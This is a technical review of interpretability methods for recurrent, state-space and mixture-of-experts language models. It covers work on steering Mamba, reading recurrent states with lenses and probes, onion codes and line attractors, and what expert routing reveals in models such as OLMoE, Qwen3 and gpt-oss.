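They first looked for a layer that was limiting the model by splitting the weights into sparsely used parts and computing statistics for each layer. Layer 20 had an entropy of 1.19, compared with an average of 1.04 for layers 0 to 18. Removing it also had a larger effect than removing any other layer. It changed the model's predictions by 813 on a standard measure of divergence, while removing either neighbouring layer changed them by 1.

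Next they chose what to adjust within layer 20. They used the hidden attention matrix to combine the layer's states into one vector of 768 numbers, then kept the 668 "activation subspaces" (in effect, coordinates of this vector) that varied most from text to text. They take high variation as a sign that a coordinate depends on the time step Δ. Setting each of the 668 to zero in turn reduced next-token prediction accuracy by at least 2% for 435 coordinates and made little difference for another 155.

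The final step was to multiply the first group by 5 and the second by 2 whenever the model ran. Mohan and colleagues chose these factors on general text, without retraining the model or tuning it to any test. They applied the same procedure to other SSMs and report an average improvement of 8.27% on six benchmarks. The conference abstract gives the number of SSMs as five and the full paper gives it as seven, but the average is the same in both.

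The gains were smaller in larger models. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, steering raised Mamba-130M's average score from 72.6% to 78.3%, but Mamba-2.8B's only from 85.1% to 86.8%. The texts were also only 1,000 tokens long, which is short for a long-context test.

Zeroing and multiplying activations provides causal evidence that these coordinates affect performance. The evidence for a *bottleneck*, a point where too much information has to pass through too few parameters, is weaker. Layer 20 had the highest effective rank and entropy of any group of layers, and both usually indicate that a layer spreads its activity widely. The intervention was also broad, amplifying 590 of the 768 coordinates. The layer that matters most also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues patched this model's recurrent states on repeated phrases, layer 17 had several times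 the effect of layer 20.

As a control, Mohan and colleagues also applied the same steering to other layers and to random coordinates, and tested each version on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following. Every alternative did worse than their chosen target, but the chosen target scored 72.5%, the same as the unmodified model. This conflicts with their report elsewhere that steering improved Mamba's IFEval result by 17.5%. They also call that the largest gain on any benchmark but give Mamba's average gain as 23.32%, and an average cannot be higher than the largest value.

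As a further test, they built a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, and trained it from scratch. At 130 million parameters, it scored 81.7% on RULER, better than the steered model. But Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, and Mohan and colleagues lacked the computing power to test each one separately. One change adds sparse attention, which could improve recall from long texts even if layer 20 was never a bottleneck.

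### Which tools carry over, and to what size of model

Tools that work on the residual stream need little or no change, but tools that act on attention heads or feed-forward layers have to be applied to other parts of the model.

| Tool | Change needed for a recurrent model | Largest recurrent model tested | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | none | RWKV, 3B | correlational | Paulo and colleagues |
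| Probes | none | Mamba, 2.8B | correlational | Paulo and colleagues |
| Steering vectors | none; the state is an additional target | RWKV, 7B | causal | Paulo and colleagues |
| SAE feature matching | none | Mamba, 2.8B | correlational | Wang and colleagues |
| Fact editing | edit a projection matrix instead of a feed-forward layer | Mamba, 2.8B | causal | Sharma and colleagues |
| Attention knockout | zero entries of the hidden attention matrix | Falcon-Mamba, 7B | causal | Endy and colleagues |
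| Circuit discovery | patch the convolution and the SSM separately | Mamba, 370M | causal | Ensign and Garriga-Alonso |

These models are tiny by 2026 standards. Kimi K3 is 400 times the size of the largest models in the table and more than 7,000 times the size of the one in which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced a circuit. It is also a hybrid, with both recurrent and attention routes between tokens, so a researcher who blocks only one may see no effect because information can still travel through the other.

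## What does a recurrent state hold, and can it be read?

A transformer's attention cache has a separate entry for each token, so an analyst can inspect the entry for the fifth token, delete it, or replace it with one from another text. A recurrent model instead keeps a single state, in which the contributions of different tokens can overlap.

### Storing pairs in one matrix

The overlap is easiest to see in linear attention, the kind of recurrence that Kimi K3 uses. Each head's state is a matrix *S*. For every token, the layer computes a key *k* and a value *v* and adds the matrix $v k^\top$, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is $v_i k_j$. To recall something, the layer multiplies the state by a query *q*. After two tokens,

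$$S = v_1 k_1^\top + v_2 k_2^\top, \qquad S q = (k_1 \cdot q)\,v_1 + (k_2 \cdot q)\,v_2$$

Suppose both keys have length 1 and the query equals $k_1$. If the keys are at right angles, the layer returns $v_1$ exactly. If their dot product is 0.6, it returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, which mixes part of the other value into the right one.

For example, let the keys be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). The state is then

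$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the first key returns (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). But storing the values (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) under the orthogonal keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the same matrix. Someone who has only the matrix cannot tell which pairs went into it. An analyst has to record the keys and values as the model writes them, or know which queries the model will use later.

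Interference grows with the number of pairs. As with features in superposition, at most *d* keys of *d* numbers each can all be at right angles to one another. If the keys point in random directions, a typical dot product is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and after *n* pairs the unwanted part of the answer is about $\sqrt{(n-1)/d}$ times as large as the wanted part. With 128 numbers per key, the unwanted part is about half as large as the wanted part after 33 pairs and about equally large after 129. In Mamba-1, the vector *B*, which acts as the key, has only 16 numbers, although differences in decay between channels also help separate tokens.

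Newer recurrent layers, including Kimi Delta Attention, reduce interference with the gated delta rule, as *STEPQuant* (2026) describes. Before the layer stores a new pair, it looks up what the state already returns for the new key, and writes only the difference. In the notation used here, the version in *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing recurrent states, is

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - a_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

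where $a_t$ is the share of the old state that the layer keeps and $\beta_t$ is the strength of the write. According to *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), this lets a model update what it has stored "without catastrophic overwriting". That is clearly true when a key comes up again, because the new value replaces the old one instead of adding to it. When two keys merely resemble each other, the rule favours the newer pair. In the example above, with $a_t$ and $\beta_t$ both 1, the second key would return $v_2$ exactly, but the first would return $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, which is worse than before.

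The delta rule also makes analysis harder, because what each token writes to the state depends on what is already there. *DeltaTrace* (2026) assigns credit for an output to individual input tokens. To credit an early token, it has to work back through every later update to the state.

### Measuring influence with control theory

In control theory, controllability is the degree to which an input can steer the state of a linear system. Mabrok and Zafari applied the idea to Mamba with an Influence Score that adds up the size of a token's effect on its own output and on every later one:

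$$I(k) = \sum_{j \ge k} \left\| C_j\,A_j \cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k \right\|$$

This amounts to adding the absolute values in one column of the hidden attention matrix. In the earlier three-token example, the scores are 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.35 for the first token, 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the second and 0.6 for the third.

In three Mamba models of 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scores were 6 to 11 times higher in late layers than in early ones. The abstract reports a strong recency bias, but in the experiment on position, later tokens averaged only 0.75 to 0.97 times the score of earlier ones. An early token can affect more later outputs, so its score sums more terms, which alone could explain why it is higher. Because the score sums absolute values, it also counts effects that would cancel in the real model. None of the six experiments checks whether a high-scoring token changes the output more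 than a low-scoring one, so the score describes the weights but has not yet been tested as a measure of what the model remembers.

### How small models learn to recall pairs

Associative recall is the standard test of whether a model can store pairs and retrieve them. A prompt such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" lists letters with their numbers and then repeats one letter, so the correct continuation is 3. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of seven architectures on prompts with 32 pairs. The best transformers gave the correct answer a probability of 100%. The figure was 98.9% for Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, 90.3% for Mamba and 85.3% for DeltaNet. Two older recurrent designs, H3 and Hyena, did much worse.

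Arora and colleagues then used activation patching to find out how each model did it. They replaced the C in the list with another letter, so the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activation at one token as it entered the second layer. In transformers and Based, restoring it at the 3 recovered the answer. The first layer had therefore copied information about the C to the 3, and the second layer used that information to find the 3 later. This is induction, the same two-step method that the pair of attention heads described earlier uses. In Mamba, only restoring the activation at the final C worked, so a single layer seemed to do the whole task.

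Mamba could not learn the task when its convolution covered only the current token, but it succeeded when the convolution covered two tokens. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the convolution moved the letter to the token after its number, where the next pair begins. The SSM then only had to retrieve the combination. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, but within a single layer. Their result agrees with the one-token delay that two groups found in Mamba models trained on ordinary text.

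The mechanism a model learns depends on the task as well as the architecture. In a second task, the related tokens could be several positions apart, like "John" and "chicken" in "John had some chicken". Mamba learned this task even without a convolution, giving the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, and it used two-layer induction like a transformer's. These models have a few layers and artificial vocabularies, so the results show what each architecture can learn, but not what a large language model does.

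### Gather-and-aggregate heads in large models and hybrids

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for the equivalent mechanism in trained language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which SSMs do worse than their general knowledge would suggest. To answer, a model has to find the right option in the prompt and return its letter. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, a head they call the gather head condenses each option into the line break at its end, and an aggregate head in the next layer picks the line break for the right answer. When they cut the model down to its first 18 layers, with one head in each of the last two, it still scored 66%. Removing either head lowered its score to about 25%, the level of guessing, but did not change its results on tests of knowledge.

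The same two steps appear in SSMs, but less sharply. Bick and colleagues restricted the selected parts of two SSMs so that they could only gather within an option or aggregate across line breaks, and MMLU accuracy did not fall. One of the two, Llamba-8B, was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer and has its heads in the same layers, so it may have inherited the mechanism. Falcon-Mamba-7B had no such teacher, so it is better evidence. SSMs also need more aggregate heads, and these heads pick up tokens next to the line break as well. One aggregate head was enough for 98% of the cut-down Llama's score, whereas Falcon-Mamba needed four of its smaller ones to reach 86%.

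Bick and colleagues found a shared mechanism where Arora and colleagues had reported different ones, and they attribute the difference to the small models and artificial tasks. But the two accounts agree that a recurrent model first combines neighbouring tokens and later retrieves the combination. An analyst should therefore look for a fact in the state at the token where the model combined the fact's parts, which may be a line break or the start of the next item.

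In hybrids, attention takes over the second step. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues picked nine attention heads that mattered for MMLU and blocked only their ability to aggregate at the final token. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9% even though every SSM layer was intact, while knowledge scores stayed at 70%. In a separate experiment, they took a version of Llamba that scored 33% and replaced a single layer with the original attention layer, which raised the score to 50%. Replacing most other layers had little effect or lowered it. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) bases a hybrid design on these results. The results also mean that a hybrid's recurrent state may be the wrong place to look for exact details from the prompt, because the model can fetch those through attention.

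### The Jacobian lens

An analyst can know where a model combines tokens without knowing what its state contains at a given moment. Wang and Reid tried to translate Mamba's state into words by adapting the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed this lens for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

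The J-lens measures what an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer, it averages the effect of small changes in the residual vector *h* on the final layer's vectors at the same token and all later ones, over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

If an entry of this matrix is 3, raising the corresponding number at layer $\ell$ by 0.01 raises the corresponding number in the final vector by about 0.03 on average. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, which corrects for changes of coordinates between layers, and then ranks words with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens does only the second step. Averaging over many prompts isolates what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one context. The basic version can only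 name concepts that are single tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a model uses the concepts this lens reveals for more than preparing its output. It could keep these concepts active on request and use them as intermediate steps in reasoning, and suppressing them impaired its complex reasoning but not its fluency. They compare this with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes through a shared workspace. The comparison concerns function only, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, discuss the similarities and their limits in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*.

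### Which concepts the lens finds in Mamba

For the state version, Wang and Reid took the same kind of derivative with respect to the recurrent state, including effects that pass through later states. They tested it on Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3. They used the six kinds of task mentioned earlier, in which the model needs a concept that the prompt leaves out. One prompt said that the US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with a blank. The answer is Canada, and the hidden step is Seattle. The score is 1 if the lens always ranks the hidden concept first in at least one layer, and 0 if the concept never reaches the top 100. For Mamba-2, the scores were:

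| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined | Shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of arithmetic operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

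The shuffled state scored low, so the lens is not just finding words by chance among many layers. In each of the four models, combining the recurrent state with the residual stream beat the residual stream alone on at least five of the six tasks. This is good evidence that a recurrent state contains readable concepts, and that some of them are hard to find elsewhere.

A concept can also stay readable for longer in the state than in the residual stream. In the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at layer 28 ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", and came back at the last token. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end and never reached the top 100 in the state,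 yet Mamba-2 answered correctly.

Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared in the lens's top five at some layer. Toward the end of the list, the lens found 7.5 words in the state of Mamba-1 and 6.7 in that of Mamba-2, against 2.1 in the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B. A transformer would keep the words in its attention cache, which the lens did not read, so the difference does not mean that Mamba remembers more. The count also depends heavily on how many layers the lens covers. For Mamba-1 it was only 0.3 before Wang and Reid extended the lens from a few layers to all 63 it can cover.

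### What happens when researchers change the state

If the model uses the concepts in its state, changing them should change its answers. Wang and Reid first tried simple naming. A prompt asked for a member of a category, and they tried to turn the model's answer from, say, Canada to Brazil by editing the middle layers. One method, coordinate exchange, swaps the amounts of the two concepts in the activation. A swap can go the wrong way. If the amounts are −2 for Canada and −1 for Brazil, it makes Brazil weaker. Wang and Reid's alternative always moves the activation *x* from the old direction *a* toward the new direction *b*:

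$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

On Mamba-2, this method put the new word among the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials when it edited the residual stream and the state together, compared with 114 for the exchange. Editing the state alone succeeded in 258 of the same trials, and reversing the direction of the edit reduced that to zero. The two methods make changes of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't show which works better for a given size of edit.

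Getting a model to *use* the new concept was much harder. If the hidden step is Brazil and the researcher replaces it with Mexico, a question about the country's language should now produce "Spanish". Coordinate exchange achieved this in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials on the Mamba models, and in 5 on Pythia. Wang and Reid's own method often made the model answer "Mexico" instead. On Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the right new answer in 16 of 90 trials, but editing the residual stream as well reduced that to zero. Even without edits, the Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, which leaves little room for an edit to succeed.

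The strongest evidence against the idea of a workspace in the state comes from an experiment by Wang and Reid. They removed up to ten of the most active readable directions from Mamba-2's state at every token, in all 33 middle layers, and all 37 of the model's correct answers stayed correct. This suggests that the readable part of the state was not necessary for any of those answers, though the model may have had copies of the concepts in the residual stream, or ten directions may have been too few.

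Other tests of a workspace also gave mixed results. Wang and Reid inserted a concept into the state and supplied the start of an affirmative reply. Mamba-3 then named the concept in 49 of 101 trials and the Nemotron hybrid in 93 of 99, but Mamba-2 did so in only 4 of 99 and Mamba-1 in none. Instructions to focus on a concept did not make it more readable in any model's state than in a control condition. The transformer Pythia also failed this test, but a 27-billion-parameter transformer passed it in Wang and Reid's earlier work, so the failures may be due to small model size rather than recurrence.

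### Line attractors in older recurrent networks

Researchers had been reading recurrent states for years before Mamba, in networks small enough to examine as a whole. Their main method, taken from the study of dynamical systems, was to find fixed points, which are states that the network leaves unchanged when it receives no input. Sussillo and Barak showed in 2013 how to use these points to explain trained networks. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative.

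If *F* is the network's update rule and *N* the number of units, the method starts from states that occur in normal use and adjusts them to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 approximate fixed points, or resting states, in each network. They lay along a line, an arrangement called a line attractor. A word such as "delicious" pushed the state toward one end, "mediocre" pushed it toward the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. Although the network's hundreds of units look chaotic individually, together they in effect keep a running total of sentiment.

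To measure how long the total lasts, they approximated the update near each fixed point by a matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of this matrix gives the share of the state in one direction that survives each token, and the memory in that direction lasts about $1/|\log|\lambda||$ tokens. Memory lasts about 100 tokens for an eigenvalue of 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. In the slowest-fading direction, it lasted about 1,000 tokens, long enough for reviews that averaged 175 words. Most other directions faded quickly. The same structure appeared in four kinds of recurrent network and on three datasets.

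This strongly supports the view that recurrent states can be readable, but the task needs only one number, and tasks with more categories need more. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into *N* classes typically have attractors that form a shape of *N* − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes. Next-word prediction has tens of thousands of possible outcomes, and no comparably simple shape is likely to cover them. Searching for fixed points would also reveal little within a single Mamba layer. With no input, the layer multiplies each number in its state by a factor below 1, so the only fixed point is zero. The decay rates are still informative, and an analyst can read them directly from the layer's parameters and inputs.

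### Onion codes

The clearest evidence that a recurrent state can be hard to read comes from Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of recurrent network, to repeat up to nine random symbols from a set of 30. Most interpretability tools are built on the assumption that a network stores each feature along its own direction, which here would mean a separate direction for each symbol in each position, or 270 in all.

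GRUs with 512 or more numbers in their state did give each position its own set of directions. Exchanging those parts between two states changed the output as predicted in 91% to 100% of cases. In networks with 48 or 64 numbers, the same test succeeded in none. Those networks store every position along the *same* directions, at different scales. The sequence b, d, a might become

$$h = b + 0.1\,d + 0.01\,a$$

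The largest term determines the first output. The network then subtracts that term, so the next largest determines the next output, and so on. When Csordás and colleagues edited states on this assumption, the output changed as intended in 83% to 87% of cases. In networks with 64-number states, ordinary linear and nonlinear probes could not recover the whole sequence from the state, but a probe that removed one symbol at a time reached 98%.

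A failed probe therefore does not prove that a state lacks the information. The J-lens has the same weakness because it also reads the state through a fixed linear map. SSMs might be prone to onion codes because their decay shrinks older inputs step by step. If a state keeps a tenth of its old value at each token, it contains the last three inputs at scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes can arise in SSMs and transformers but did not test this. The codes may not be common in large models, since they appeared only where the state had limited capacity and they suit recall in a fixed order, not the retrieval of arbitrary items.

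### A readable plan in a Sokoban network

The most detailed account of any recurrent state comes from *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. The network has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times before every move. Its state consists of 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board.

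Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 of them store the network's plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the plan is to push a box right when it reaches that square. Changing the values in the movement channels made the network take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 88.1% of cases. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Since the larger number of channels could explain some of that difference, they also erased a random 37 of the plan channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%.

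Once the researchers could read the plan, they could also explain how the weights construct it. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. As the researchers predicted from this account, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40 by 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. The main features also appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

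Earlier researchers had found the same plan with linear probes, but their probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with it. For the player's own movements, edits based on probes worked in 20.7% of cases, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels. The network was readable partly because its design ties each number in the state to a square on the board, so a person can compare the two directly. A language model's state has no such correspondence. Even in this network, 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained.

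## What does a router's choice of experts reveal?

The router in an MoE layer makes a discrete choice of experts for every token, and an analyst can record these choices. A dense layer offers no such record. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b picks 4 of 32 experts in each layer, which allows 35,960 combinations. One choice can therefore carry about 15 bits of information, and the choices in all 24 layers can carry about 360 bits per token.

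A router usually scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's vector *x* and a learned vector for that expert, $s_i = w_i \cdot x$. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out that only information a linear readout can extract can affect this choice. The onion codes found in small recurrent networks would therefore have little effect on routing. Tokens with similar vectors also get similar scores, whatever makes them similar. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects this geometry and not necessarily expertise in a domain.

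### Early searches for topic experts

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) found little sign that experts specialise by subject in Mixtral-8x7B, which picks 2 of 8 experts per token. They counted the tokens each expert received in the first, middle and last layers from different parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts. The router sent tokens from physics and maths papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers to the experts in nearly the same proportions. The proportions differed only for a set of synthetic maths problems, and only marginally.

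The form of the text mattered more. The router sent indentation in code to the same experts, and it often did the same with the word "self" in Python. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24% to 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024), a study of openly developed models with 32 experts per layer, found that routing depended mostly on the token's identity. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". "Have", "has" and "had" shared one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" shared another. One expert seemed to specialise in code and maths because it tended to receive equals signs and line breaks, which are common in both. Routing differed more clearly between natural languages, which mostly use different tokens, than between topics.

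OpenMoE's routing by token identity formed very early in training and persisted even when the developers cut the share of code in the data from 52% to 20% and changed the training objective. An early DeepSeek model also routed by token identity, but Mixtral did not. *OpenMoE* suggests that Mixtral differs because it probably started from a trained dense model, whose vectors already reflected context.

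Muennighoff, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, turned such observations into standard measures for their own open model, which has 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters. They measured domain specialisation, vocabulary specialisation, how often pairs of experts run together, and how routing settles during training. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) later adapted three of these measures to compare routing rules.

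Token identity explains less of the routing in some newer models. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict routing from a table of the experts most often used for each token. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, and has a maximum of 1. The table scored 0.564 in layer 11 of OLMoE. In gpt-oss-20b it scored 0.472 in layer 4 but only 0.296 in layer 12, so the middle layers of that model depend much more on context.

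### How training shapes the record

Load balancing alone makes pure topic experts unlikely. If a layer picks 4 of 32 experts for each token and balances them perfectly, each expert processes 12.5% of all tokens. If medicine makes up 1% of the training text, a medical expert also has to process many other tokens. If code makes up half of the text, it takes up the capacity of 16 experts.

The amount of text over which developers balance the load also matters. Lasy and colleagues argue that a small batch may contain only a few topics, so balancing forces the tokens of each topic onto many experts. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens probably cover many topics. It is more relevant to DeepSeek-V4, whose training penalizes imbalance within a single text.

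Experts whose load was balanced during training can still be overloaded later. In *OpenMoE*, multilingual text and text containing instructions overloaded some experts. Each expert in that model processes a limited number of tokens and drops the rest, so the expert the router chooses for a token may never process it. To analyze a model with such a limit, an analyst needs a record of which experts processed each token, as well as the router's scores.

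The routing rule also affects whether experts specialize by domain. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two kinds of router in small models with 8 experts. Under the standard rule, which picks a fixed number of experts, most experts received tokens from every domain at a roughly uniform rate. Under the alternative, which runs every expert with a positive score, one expert in layer 5 received more than half of the tokens from each of three sources rich in code and LaTeX. Mixtral's lack of topic experts is therefore not a general property of MoE models.

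Some models also have shared experts, which are active for every token. Developers add them to hold common knowledge so that the other experts can specialise. Because the router never chooses the shared experts, the routing record contains no information about what they do, even if they perform much of the layer's computation.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the same few experts dominate whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the multiple-choice test MMLU, whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. For each domain, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them. They defined each layer's "standing committee" as the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of domains and had the best combinations of high and stable rank.

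The committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. Different domains also shared most of their top experts. In each of the three models, the experts common to two domains made up, on average, 87% of the two sets combined.

These numbers seem to conflict with load balancing, but this may be because Wang and colleagues, by default, recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way in every subject, for example with "Answer:". A router that depended mainly on the token and its immediate context would pick the same experts in every domain, even if it balanced the load perfectly over ordinary text.

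Their measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, fits this reading. It is 0 if all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 if one expert receives everything. A router that always gave equal weight to the same 8 experts would score 0.875 with a pool of 64 and 0.938 with a pool of 128. OLMoE, which has 64 experts, scored 0.896, and Qwen3, which has 128, scored 0.947. Choosing 8 experts from a larger pool in itself raises the coefficient, though Wang and colleagues take Qwen3's higher score as a sign that larger pools increase the dominance of a few experts.

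They also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web texts in ten languages, grouped by region, and again found small committees with a large share of the weight. Some experts recurred across the two kinds of text, but most committee members were different. In the 14 layers for which they list committees on both kinds of text, the web committees have 28 members, and only 8 of these belong to the MMLU committee of the same layer. About one would match by chance. Membership also changed when OLMoE selected 6 experts instead of 8, with only 39% of the original members remaining.

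Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees matter by blocking one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one, and the share of prompts with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. This is causal evidence that the model needs these experts, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the results with blocking other experts of similar weight. With the late committee blocked, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The intervention may therefore have disrupted how the model gives answers as well as its knowledge or reasoning.

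The researchers also propose that committees anchor reasoning and grammar, because the router repeatedly sends them words such as "which", "suppose" and "the". A router that chose experts only by token identity would do the same, so this is weak evidence that these experts control reasoning.

### Experts for particular languages

The evidence for specialisation by language is stronger. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same reading-comprehension material in many languages, which largely removes differences of topic. The model used similar experts for related languages and for languages with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Chinese and Japanese. Routing differed more between languages in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

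Chen and colleagues then looked for experts that one language used far more than the others did, and prevented the router from choosing them. They tested the model on maths problems in eight languages:

| Layers where they blocked a language's own experts | Average accuracy | Swahili accuracy | French accuracy | French language consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.5% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
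| early | 73.1% | 6.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| middle | 83.6% | 48.0% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| late | 78.4% | 20.4% | 88.0% | 3.6% |

The last column measures how consistently the model answered French questions in French. With the late French experts blocked, the model solved the problems as well as before but mixed in other languages. With the early Swahili experts blocked, it could hardly solve the problems, and Chen and colleagues found that this kind of intervention made the model misread the questions. As a useful control, blocking another language's experts had little effect.

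They conclude that the middle layers are largely independent of language. But those layers also have the fewest language-specific experts, so the intervention removed less there. They also raised the scores of middle-layer experts associated with English while the model worked in other languages. Average accuracy on a second set of maths problems rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, with most of the gain in Swahili.

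### Super experts

An expert can be essential without standing out in the counts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, ranked experts by the size of the largest number in their output. Three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts reached 744, 540 and 430, while the fourth reached only 63.5. Removing these three almost destroyed the model's ability to reason:

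| Change to Qwen3-30B-A3B in reasoning mode | Average score on five tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.4% | 80.0% |
| three super experts removed | 4.0% | 0% |
| three random experts removed from the same layers | 69.0% | 80.0% |

On another set of maths problems, the damaged model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Su and colleagues found the same effect in DeepSeek-R1, where 10 of 15,677 experts were super experts.

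These experts are critical on the first token of a text, where the router gives them exceptionally high scores and they write huge values into the residual stream in layers 1 to 3. Later attention heads then direct much of their attention to this token, which serves as an "attention sink" by absorbing attention that a head doesn't use elsewhere. Removing the super experts reduced the attention on this token by about 90% in most layers. Dense models have attention sinks too, but in MoE models a few identifiable experts produce them.

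Wang and colleagues describe super experts as experts that the router uses unusually often, but Su and colleagues define them by the size of their output. The difference matters because an expert with a router weight of 0.1 and an output of length 100 adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream, while one with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1 adds a vector of length only 0.6. A super expert has its most important effect at the first token, which is only one of the 2,000 tokens in a text of that length, so a count of how often the router picks each expert would barely reflect it.

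### The superposed specialisation hypothesis

If experts don't specialise by topic, they may still specialise in something narrower. Lasy and colleagues note that text contains far more fine-grained categories, such as anatomy or the names of diseases, than a layer has experts, so each expert must serve several. The *domain* specialisation hypothesis is that related categories share an expert, so one expert might handle all of medicine. Lasy and colleagues favour the *superposed* specialisation hypothesis, that an expert serves a collection of unrelated categories.

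They give two reasons to expect this. One is the effect of load balancing on small batches. The other is that superposition causes little interference between features that seldom occur together. Descriptions of injuries and of electronic circuits rarely coincide, so one expert can process both with little interference, whereas two branches of medicine would often come up together. The routing choice can then be polysemantic even if the neurons inside each expert are monosemantic.

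To test the hypothesis, they used SAE features as the fine-grained categories. They took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one domain, its features should fall into a single cluster. They fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for random features. Each expert's features are therefore more closely related than chance would predict, but far from sharing a single subject.

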